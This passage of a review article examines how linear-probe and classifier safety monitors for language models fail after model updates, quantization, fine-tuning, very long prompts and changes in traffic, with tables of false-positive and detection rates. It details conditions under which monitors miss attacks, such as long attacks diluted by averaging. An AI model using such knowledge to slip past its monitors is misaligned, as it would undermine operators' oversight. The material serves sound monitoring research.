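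In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. Shire and Kim calculate that for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine with the probe's weights averages about 0.012 in absolute value. A change in such a direction can still shift the score noticeably if it is long enough. If each feature is measured in its own standard deviations and the features are assumed, unrealistically, to be uncorrelated, an update that moves the typical feature by 0.6 standard deviations has a length of about 38. In a random direction, such an update moves the average score by about 0.5 standard deviations, enough to triple the false-positive rate or cut it to a quarter.

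### Translation and attenuation

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compares two of these breaks on constructed scores. The paper is about quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that the model takes fewer resources to run. Developers often fit a probe to the full-precision model and then use it on the quantized one. Some quantization methods add a constant offset to parts of the hidden state, which can translate all the scores by the same amount. Quantization can also attenuate the signal, so that harmful and benign cases differ less while the noise from other directions stays the same.

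Varshney generated 1,200 cases with 64 features and applied both changes in known amounts. The last column of the table shows the slope from a regression of the new scores on the old ones.

| Change | AUROC | Accuracy at the old threshold | Accuracy with a refitted threshold | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
| Large translation | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
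| Signal cut to 0.6 of its size | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.69 |
| Signal cut to 0.3 of its size | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 | 0.45 |

After the large translation, the classifier was close to guessing, although AUROC was unchanged. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. After attenuation, it recovered only 17% to 37% of what a fully retrained probe would have regained, because the scores overlapped more than before and a new threshold cannot undo that. When there was no shift, refitting lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.735 to 0.719.

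AUROC fell in the attenuation runs, but that alone doesn't identify the cause. Varshney therefore recommends running the same prompts through both versions of the model and regressing the new scores on the old. A slope of 1 with a changed intercept points to translation, and a slope below 1 points to attenuation. The regression needs no labels, but the slope depends on which prompts are used. In the invented monitor whose gap halves, an equal mix of harmful and benign prompts gives a slope of 0.6. Benign prompts alone give a slope of exactly 1 because their scores have not changed. They would reveal attenuation only if the update had also shrunk the differences among their scores.

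The experiment measures overall accuracy rather than error rates at a threshold in the tail, so it provides little evidence about spread. Varshney notes that constructed changes show what a statistic can detect, but not how often real updates cause each kind of failure.

### When only the base rate changes

Label shift has an exact counterpart in the econometric vocabulary: it changes an intercept. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are harmful. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a prompt $x$ is harmful, here in logarithms:

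$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid\text{harmful})}{p(x\mid\text{benign})} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first term on the right compares how common such a prompt is among harmful prompts with how common it is among benign ones. Label shift does not change this term, so the log-odds of every prompt move by the same amount. If the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, the prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11, and all log-odds fall by $\log 11 \approx 2.40$. A prompt that was equally likely to be harmful or benign now has odds of 1 to 11 of being harmful, or a probability of 8%.

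For the invented monitor, the log-odds are $4s - 8 + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, where $s$ is the score. Label shift changes only the constant. When the gap between the classes halves, $4s - 8$ becomes $2s - 2$, so the coefficient on the score halves too. In this sense, a loss of separation is a slope break, although the mean of the harmful scores has also moved.

Social scientists have long used this result, because they often create a label shift on purpose. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of pairs of countries, counted once for each year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations were at war. Collecting detailed data on all the peaceful pairs would waste effort, so they recommend using every war and a small random sample of the rest. A logistic regression, which models the log-odds as a linear function of the predictors,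 still estimates the slopes correctly on such a sample. Only the estimated intercept $\hat\beta_0$ needs a correction:

$$\hat\beta_0 - \log\!\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)\left(\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of wars in the full population and $\bar y$ is their share in the sample. For a sample with equal numbers of wars and peaceful pairs, the correction is −5.67. For a monitor trained at a 10% base rate and used at 1%, it is −2.40, as above.

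The correction requires random sampling within each class. King and Zeng give the example of a study that violates this by taking its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy subjects from the general population, so the groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care. A monitor has the same problem if its harmful training prompts come from hired testers and its benign ones from ordinary users, because the harmful prompts in live traffic may look quite different from the testers' prompts.

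In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) write the adjustment as a multiplication of odds and stress that the original score must be a meaningful probability. AUROC doesn't test this, because it measures how well the score would perform if it were perfectly calibrated.

Label shift does not change the operating point, but it can still matter to the operator. When the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful falls from 91% to 49%. An operator who wants to minimise total errors should then raise the threshold from 2.55 to 3.15.

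An operator who sees only the average score over all traffic could easily move the threshold the other way by mistake. When the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, that average falls from 0.40 to 0.04. The operator might conclude that all scores had drifted down by 0.36 and lower the threshold to match, from 2.326 to 1.966. The false-positive rate would then rise from 1% to about 2.5%.

Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that the mean of unlabelled data cannot show whether the scores have shifted or the class frequencies have changed. They take two classes with normally distributed scores, whose means are equally far above and below a threshold of zero. If the means are 2 and −2 and the standard deviations are 1, the overall mean rises from 0 to 1 when every score rises by 1, and also when the upper class grows from 50% to 75%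 of cases. Moving the threshold to the new mean cuts the error rate from 8% to 2.3% in the first case but raises it from 2.3% to 12% in the second. Other features of the data, such as the shape of the score distribution, may distinguish the two cases.

### The seven sources, one by one

| Source of forecast error | Counterpart in a monitor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Location shift after the forecast origin | The average score of a class moves after launch | Error rates change at once |
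| Slope break after the forecast origin | Separation changes | Detection changes, even if false alarms do not |
| Misspecified deterministic terms | The operator sets the threshold on the wrong mix of benign prompts | The false-positive rate is wrong from the first day |
| Misspecified stochastic terms | The probe lacks a useful feature | Detection is weaker, but equally so in validation and in use |
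| Measurement error at the forecast origin | No direct one; wrong labels in the calibration set come closest | The threshold is too high or too low |
| Estimation uncertainty | The threshold depends on a handful of prompts | The false-positive rate is off target by a fixed amount |
| Innovation errors | Some benign prompts look like attacks, and some attacks look benign | These are the errors the operator has accepted |

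The taxonomy fits monitors worst on slope breaks. These are a lesser danger in forecasting, but the equivalent in a monitor, a loss of separation between benign and harmful prompts, can be the most harmful break and the hardest to notice. Innovation errors also play a different role in a monitor, because their variance is part of the scores' spread, which determines how many benign prompts score above the threshold.

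The category of misspecified deterministic terms applies well to a score with a threshold. Suppose half of the calibration prompts are in English, with a mean score of 0, and half are in other languages, with a mean of 0.5. A single threshold of about 2.65 flags the intended 1% of prompts overall, but 0.4% of those in English and 1.6% of the rest. If the service then expands abroad and receives a larger share of non-English prompts, the overall rate rises towards 1.6%, although neither group's scores have changed. As in forecasting, the operator could have found this problem beforehand by testing the groups separately.

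Measurement error has no close equivalent because a monitor has no forecast origin in the economic sense. It scores the exact text of each prompt, not a provisional figure. It also carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so a shift in the scores has its full effect immediately, as in a static regression. However, the calibration labels can be wrong. If five of 1,000 calibration prompts labelled benign are actually harmful and score above nearly all the others, the operator will set the threshold at about 2.58 instead of 2.33. The true false-positive rate is then 0.5%, and detection falls to 92%.

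Estimation uncertainty can matter more here than the forecasting table suggests. If an operator repeatedly drew 1,000 calibration prompts and set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, the actual rate would average 1%, but 95% of the time it would fall between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. In practice, the operator draws only one calibration set and may keep the threshold for months. If the threshold is too low at the start, it stays too low for every prompt in that time, as if there had been a small location shift on the day of launch.

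## What happens when the model under a monitor is updated?

An update to the underlying language model is the structural break whose effect on a monitor is easiest to isolate. Researchers can run the same labeled prompts through the old and new models, so any change in the scores comes from the update. Economists cannot make this comparison because they observe each year's events in only one version of the economy.

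### Eighteen tests of a fixed threshold

Shire and Kim made this comparison for 16 updates between publicly available models of up to 9 billion parameters. They used two collections of harmful and benign prompts, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, and tested two of the updates on both, which gives 18 cases. In each case they trained a linear probe on the old model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new model. Since a 1% threshold depends on a few prompts, they split the benign prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the results.

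The updates came in two batches. The first has seven updates, all starting from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Six lead to the instruction-tuned release and one to a newer base model. Of the nine updates in the second batch, four are new releases of instruction-tuned models and five are single steps of post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant.

In the first batch, the monitor failed closed in eight of nine cases, meaning that its false-positive rate at least doubled. In the second, it failed closed in two of nine and failed open in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, even in the Mistral update described earlier, where false positives rose about fifteenfold. Some of the other cases:

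| Update | New false-positive rate as a multiple of the old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
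| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

Whenever the monitor failed closed, it also caught more harmful prompts, so the downside was extra false alarms. The dangerous case is in the last row, where detection fell by half, almost no benign prompt raised an alarm any more, and AUROC fell by only 0.004. This single case can't show how often updates make a monitor fail open.

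The two batches differ in prompt format as well as training, so comparing them doesn't establish that the first round of instruction training causes most of the failures. Shire and Kim gave every model in the first batch raw text, but gave the instruction-tuned models in the second batch their usual chat format. The results also depend on which hidden states the probe uses. When they took the hidden state at the last position of the chat format instead of averaging over the user's words, no case in the second batch failed closed, and two cases failed open that had not before.

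Sampling error makes the counts even less reliable. At the 1% target, the old threshold missed by clearly more after the update than before in only two of the seven Aegis updates. At a 5% target, which depends on more prompts, it missed by clearly more in six of the seven. Yet fewer of the 18 cases crossed the twofold line at 5% than at 1%, with five failing closed and one failing open. Shire and Kim do not know why the two tests disagree.

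Shire and Kim entered many of their predictions in a dated log before seeing the results, and they call these predictions registered. The log is their own repository, not a public registry. Of the 107 registered predictions, 69 held. The failure counts are descriptive, not registered predictions, and Shire and Kim chose the cut-offs of double and half after seeing the first scores from the first batch.

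### The mean and spread of the benign scores

Shire and Kim explain the changes with a model that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. It takes each benign prompt's old score $f$ and computes

$$\tilde f = \mu_1 + (f-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ those after it. The model then counts how many of the computed scores reach the threshold. The count is right if the update has merely moved and stretched the whole distribution.

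Suppose an update raises the mean of the monitor's scores on benign prompts from 0 to 0.3 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, while the threshold stays at 2.326. A benign prompt that used to score 1.8 now scores 2.46, so the monitor flags it. If only the mean had changed, the prompt would score 2.1 and pass. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4.6%, whereas the change in the mean alone would raise it only to 2.1%.

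Before they had any test scores from the second batch, Shire and Kim registered predictions for 63 cases (nine updates at seven layers each). The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of them (90.5%), compared with 46 for the shift in the mean alone. Both predictions held. But many of those cases had hardly moved, and a model gets such cases right almost automatically. It succeeded in 77.3% of the 22 that did move, nearly twice the rate for the mean alone. The difference is larger in the first batch, where more cases moved. There the model succeeded in 103 of 120, and the mean alone in 32. After seeing the scores, Shire and Kim picked out the cases that had moved, so these comparisons are descriptive. The model also explains changes but does not forecast them, because it needs the scores from after the update.

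In a separate test, Shire and Kim re-estimated the mean and spread of each hidden-state feature on the new model and left the probe and threshold unchanged. Re-estimating only the means still gave 76% of the improvement, pooled over the seven Aegis updates. For five of the seven updates taken individually, the improvement was too uncertain for them to compute a share.

They also fine-tuned one Mistral base model themselves to see which kinds of training change the scores. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset meant to make models safer, pushed the false-positive rate more than five times as far from its target, on a log scale, as training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. This matched their registered prediction that safety training would do more damage. They had also predicted that longer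 training would not reduce the damage, but the damage was largest after 25 steps, the shortest run.

The direction of the change mattered more than its size. After 25 steps, the average benign hidden state had moved a distance of 51 with the PKU-SafeRLHF safety data and 29 with Alpaca, with each feature measured in its own standard deviations. The cosines between these shifts and the probe's weights were 0.041 and −0.001. Multiplying distance by cosine gives a movement along the probe's direction of about 2.1 for PKU-SafeRLHF and almost zero for Alpaca.

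### Checking the monitor after an update

Shire and Kim compared ways to check whether a threshold still works, using 156 combinations of update and layer from the first batch. About 103 of the combinations were damaged, meaning the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check | Data needed | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls by at least 0.05, or to below 0.70 | Old labelled prompts, harmful and benign | 1.9% | 100% |
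| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Stored benign prompts | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false-positive rate doubles or halves | Stored benign prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |

The AUROC check missed nearly all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between the distributions of benign scores before and after the update, found almost all of it but raised false alarms in about 24 of the 53 undamaged cases. With 1,000 stored prompts, a small change in the middle of the distribution can be statistically significant and still have little effect on the top 1% of scores.

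The estimated-rate check, which applies the normal formula to the stored scores, raised about five false alarms. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well, flagging 93.6% of the damaged cases and clearing 88.6% of the rest. Shire and Kim registered a prediction that no rival check would match the estimated rate on both measures, and the prediction held against the two rivals they tested. The percentages for the estimated rate are descriptive.

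Comparing the two models' hidden states directly poorly predicted how an update would affect the monitor. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer on a common measure where 1 means identical, yet the monitor's false-positive rate more than tripled.

### A new threshold or realigned hidden states

The simplest repair is to run the stored benign prompts through the new model and recompute the threshold from their scores. In a descriptive analysis of the nine cases in the first batch, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recomputing the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, which now depends on how well the probe separates the classes in the new model. In the Mistral case on Aegis, detection had doubled at the old threshold, but once the false-positive rate was back at 1%,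 it fell to 35.1%, below the original 39.6%. In most of the other cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

Realignment is a more ambitious repair. The operator runs the same prompts through both models, fits a linear map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applies the old probe and threshold to the mapped states. Shire and Kim registered the prediction that realignment would preserve the ranking, and it did in all 162 tests. They also predicted that it would leave the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in at least six of the nine cases in each batch, and in at least six of their own nine fine-tuning runs. With a map fitted by ridge regression, this happened in all nine each time. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, it happened in six cases in the first batch, four in the second and three of the fine-tuning runs, so the prediction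 failed for the second batch and the fine-tuning runs. A registered prediction about the spread of the realigned scores failed in an earlier run, which counts against the explanation that ridge regression squeezes the scores together and so distorts the tail.

Both repairs use stored prompts. Operators might prefer live traffic, which is free and up to date, but the share of harmful prompts in it affects the result. When Shire and Kim re-estimated the feature averages on traffic with 1% harmful prompts, false positives rose to between 5 and 24 times the target. They had trained the probe on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, so the old averages lay between the two classes. The averages of live traffic lie almost at the benign mean, so ordinary prompts measured from them look more harmful than before.

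Another method flags a constant share of all traffic. If harmful prompts rise from 1% to 5% of traffic, they take up most of that share and raise the threshold. When this happened on the Aegis updates, detection fell to between 20% and 23%.

### Fine-tuning and loss of ranking

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures ranking, and by that measure none of the 18 cases would have counted as a failure. Duan trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to perform four tasks, which were spotting harmful prompts, personal data, high-stakes situations, and requests the model should refuse. With twelve kinds of update, six layers and five repetitions, this gave 2,520 usable combinations.

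| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC falls by at least 0.05 | AUROC ends below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of the combinations for the personal-data task, but in only 8% of those for requests the model should refuse. The personal-data probes started out weakest, with a median AUROC of 0.85, and two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to handle personal data differently.

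*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found a similar split. Ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC after fine-tuning that taught the model to refuse, but far less after quantization. Probes that described each hidden state by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples lost less than ordinary probes.

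Quantization can be harmful, however. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap (2026)* describes a small language model that had to approve or reject commands. After quantization to 4 bits, its AUROC fell from 0.895 to 0.830, a large drop by Duan's standard, and the share of dangerous commands it approved rose from about 41% to 89%.

Duan's criteria detect a loss of separation, while Shire and Kim's detect any large change in the false-positive rate. If the scores are normal with equal spread, a fall in AUROC from 0.946 to 0.896 cuts detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 48% to 29%, even if the threshold is reset to keep that rate exactly. Similarly, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points for Duan's harmfulness probes, although their AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024.

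The criteria don't explain everything, because the ranking losses also differ. In Shire and Kim's LoRA runs, AUROC fell by a median of about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure. They used a different model, different data and different amounts of training, and they don't explain the gap.

Whether a probe still works after an update may depend partly on where it reads the model's activations. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) applied unchanged probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The fine-tuning data were harmless, but 84 versions became noticeably more willing to answer harmful requests. At the last token of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every version, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987.

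At the last token of the chat template, just before the model begins its answer, however, the scores of harmful requests in the 84 versions had moved towards the harmless side. The gap between the mean scores of harmful and harmless requests, measured in standard deviations, had fallen to a median of 38% of its old size, and the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. Harmless requests kept their old scores, so an operator who rescored only those would have found nothing wrong.

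AUROC at that token stayed above 0.98 because the two classes started very far apart. If the scores are normally distributed, a gap of 8 standard deviations that shrinks to 38% of its size still gives an AUROC of 0.98. The same proportional loss would lower an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.73. Duan read the final token of the chat-formatted prompt and used harder tasks, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. That combination could explain much of the difference between their results, but nobody has compared the two ways of reading tokens on the same models and data.

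A probe can lose its ability to rank after an update even though the information is still in the model. New probes that Duan trained on 42 of the updated combinations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a separate test of 216 combinations, 111 needed a repair, and realignment without labels met Duan's standard in all 111. The standard is lenient, since it requires only recovering half the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. But the harmfulness probes returned to their original level, at about 0.956 compared with 0.951. Shire and Kim's results show that operators still have to measure the false-positive rate after realigning.

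### Probes across the stages of post-training

Several studies from October 2026 follow probes through post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then moves to training on preferences or rewards. Shire and Kim summarise two anonymous submissions. *The Base Case* covers the models OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and uses a threshold set for 5% false positives. The rankings held but the threshold drifted, as in Shire and Kim's own results. Updates to a model that had already been post-trained moved the threshold less than updates to a base model. This makes it more likely that the difference between Shire and Kim's two batches reflects the kind of update, and not only the prompt format.

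*Fighting the Drift* uses a stricter measure, comparing the original probe's detection rate at 1% false positives with that of a probe retrained at each stage. On OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B, most of the gap between the two appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Realignment without labels closed much of the gap, but sometimes made the probe worse. The OLMo-2 rows in the first table show a similar pattern, with a large change after supervised fine-tuning and hardly any at the next step, although the prompt format also changed at the supervised step.

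Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reaches the most optimistic conclusion, that probes can be reused on a model's successors. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to their instruction-tuned successors and to reasoning models that developers had made by fine-tuning the same bases on a stronger model's output. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompts used to develop the probes, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set. In the reasoning models, rotation alone would have left the probes with 82% to 86% of the available separation between safe and unsafe prompts, but they kept 88% to 98%. These figures support reusing the probes to rank prompts, but not reusing an old threshold.

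Post-training can make a probe's classes easier to separate. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes (2026)*, probes trained to tell true statements from false ones made fewer errors on each post-trained version of OLMo-3 than on the base model, regardless of the number of training labels.

### Simulated drift and confident errors

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each text. They then simulated a model update by disturbing the embeddings. A disturbance with a nominal size of about 0.02 lowered AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8, so an operator who watched only average confidence could miss the failure.

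One would expect random noise to produce high confidence. A logistic classifier is confident when a score is far from its decision boundary, on either side, and noise moves scores across the boundary without drawing them towards it.

Sahoo and colleagues describe a disturbance of 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula for random noise implies about 31 degrees. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise has a length of $0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, compared with 1 for the whole embedding. The noise is also drawn independently for each comment, whereas a real update applies the same new weights to all of them. In Tsatsos's experiment, a rotation of similar size did almost no harm to ranking.

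Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they add one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because a small common shift should barely change the ranking. In an appendix, they warn that real updates may produce different drift. Their result shows that confidence is a poor warning sign when separation disappears, but it gives little reason to expect such a collapse after an ordinary update.

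### A break with a known date

Hendry's forecasters learned of a location shift only after it had caused errors in their forecasts. An operator who runs the language model, or works for the company that does, often knows weeks ahead when it will be updated. The operator can score the stored prompts on the new model before any user reaches it, and release the model with a new threshold. Scoring a thousand prompts takes one pass through the model and no new labels.

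Shire and Kim make the less favourable assumption that the deployer doesn't know when an update will arrive. Even then, the deployer has the new weights after the update and can score any prompt on them.

Knowing the date also helps in planning the checks. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would lose ranking, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the task, the layer and the type of update. For types of update it had never seen, its predicted order correlated 0.72 with the actual order, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup table. Duan recommends using such predictions to decide what to check first, not to skip the checks.

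The stored prompts must include harmful ones because of shifts like the one Cao and colleagues found. Benign prompts that look dangerous need a separate test. XSTest, a public test set, contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false positives rose by 17% on their usual benign prompts, well within the twofold limit, but more than doubled on the XSTest prompts.

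## What happens when the inputs to a monitor change?

When the traffic changes and the language model stays the same, researchers can no longer compare scores for the same prompts before and after the change. This makes it harder to tell whether the scores have moved relative to the threshold, the ranking has worsened, or the relation between prompts and labels has changed.

### From short prompts to very long ones

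Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. They trained the probes on short attacks, ordinary short prompts, harmless security questions and conversations of several turns. They set the thresholds using only short attacks and ordinary short prompts unrelated to coding, whereas the ordinary short prompts in the test were all about coding. The test also included prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. The researchers kept such long prompts out of the normal training data because including them made training 22 times as expensive.

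| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, switched to highest token | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
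| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe flagged none of the ordinary long prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks. This is at odds with their statement that the weighting makes the probe raise too many false alarms on long prompts. The false alarms appeared when they replaced the weighted average with the highest-scoring token. In one probe trained with this maximum from the start, false alarms on long prompts reached 82%.

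The design they selected takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It handled long prompts almost as well as the probe trained on them. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. When they resampled these runs, the selected design beat both linear probes every time and the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat a probe found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search, only 51% of the time. These percentages account for the random starting points but not for the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

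The selected probe handled length better, but it still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of these attacks.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the two in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and prompts that score between two thresholds go to the language model. One such cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars of most settings overlap, so their order is uncertain. The language model can correct the probe's mistakes only when the score falls between the thresholds. If averaging has pulled a long attack's score below the lower one, the prompt never reaches the language model.

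### Averages and maxima over a million tokens

A calculation with invented numbers shows why both ways of combining token scores can fail. Suppose benign tokens have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack consists of 100 tokens that score 3 points higher on average.

If the prompt contains only the attack, the average score is about 3, the noise in that average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and AUROC is almost 1. If the same attack sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it raises the average by 0.0003, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, and AUROC falls to 0.59. Lowering the threshold for long prompts would achieve little, because the attack's score has not only dropped but also no longer reliably ranks above the scores of harmless prompts.

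A monitor that uses the highest token score has the opposite problem. If each benign token exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, the monitor flags a benign prompt of $n$ tokens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a false-positive rate of 1% on prompts of 1,000 tokens, $p$ must be about 0.00001, which puts the threshold at 4.26. At that threshold, the monitor flags 10% of benign prompts with 10,000 tokens, 63% of those with 100,000, and practically all of those with 900,000. The rate rises only because longer prompts contain more tokens, and a single token scoring above the threshold is enough to flag the whole prompt.

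To restore a 1% false positive rate at 900,000 tokens, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 5.59. The monitor would then miss an attack whose highest token scores 5, which it would catch in a short prompt. Extra length raises benign scores but leaves the scores of such attacks roughly unchanged, so it makes the two harder to separate as well as shifting the mean.

The effect is weaker for real tokens, which are not independent because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. By the same formula, about 14 times as many independent chances would produce the rise from 1.0% to 13.6% for the highest moving average. For the attention probe switched to the highest token, the figure is about 30 times. Averaging over ten tokens first prevents a single odd token from triggering an alarm, which probably explains much of the selected probe's success.

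### One threshold for several kinds of traffic

Kramár and colleagues report error rates at a threshold but no AUROC for these tests, so their results can't show how much of the increase in errors a new threshold would undo. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured both error rates at a threshold and AUROC. They work at Reflection AI and trained a small recurrent classifier on the hidden states of the company's Beam model. The classifier scores each token and carries a memory from one token to the next. They trained it on about a million labelled passages from sessions in which a language model uses tools to work through a task.

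They set thresholds so that the monitor flagged at most 5% of benign validation sessions, and then left them alone.

| Source of the test sessions | Benign sessions flagged | Harmful sessions detected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, real users' coding sessions | 0.6% | none in the set |
| Synthetic sessions from automated attacks | 2.5% | 97.8% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% | 92.5% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% | 98.1% |
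| Gray Swan, a data vendor | 19.3% | 89.8% |

The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, but the spread is wide even without that figure. On the main test set, which pools every source except SWE-chat, the monitor flagged 5.4% of benign sessions, close to the target. An operator who checked only that total would see no problem, but the false-positive rate could triple or fall to a tenth of its value if the mix of users changed. The multilingual calibration set had the same problem.

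The SWE-chat result also shows that long inputs don't necessarily cause false alarms. Some sessions reached a million tokens, and one high-scoring token was enough to flag a session. But training gave the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each passage, including benign passages, so the classifier learned to keep its highest scores on benign text low.

Changes in the type of traffic also hurt the ranking. Alfano and colleagues measured it with a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to 10%, scaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained only on synthetic sessions scored 0.937 on new synthetic sessions but 0.698 on deployment and vendor sessions. Training on a mixed set of about the same size raised the score on deployment and vendor sessions to 0.836. More than half of the 0.239 gap therefore came from unrepresentative training data. The remaining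 0.10 persisted with representative data, so deployment and vendor sessions may be harder to classify.

Narrower changes lowered performance much less. Training on sessions with simulated tools and testing on sessions with real ones lowered it by 0.012, which could be due to chance. The largest drop from a narrower change was 0.029, when another language model had generated the training conversations.

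Some of the monitor's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, which a language model assigned. In sessions with some harmful content, the monitor flagged 21% of the passages labelled benign, compared with 0.8% in wholly benign sessions. When Alfano and colleagues read the flagged passages from the harmful sessions, many looked harmful.

### Detectors with a frozen threshold

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a language model reads. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts in a standard collection of stand-alone prompts, then applied it unchanged to other datasets. Three of the results show quite different failures. In the last two rows, the attack is an instruction, placed inside a document, that changes the model's task, for example by making it answer in code.

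| Detector | New inputs | AUROC | Benign inputs flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M parameters | Jailbreak prompts | 0.942 → 0.993 | 1.0% → 16.6% | 53% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | Instructions in documents | 0.960 → 0.909 | 1.0% → 0.1% | 31% → 81% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Instructions in documents | 0.882 → 0.424 | 1.0% → 39.7% | 55% → 69% |

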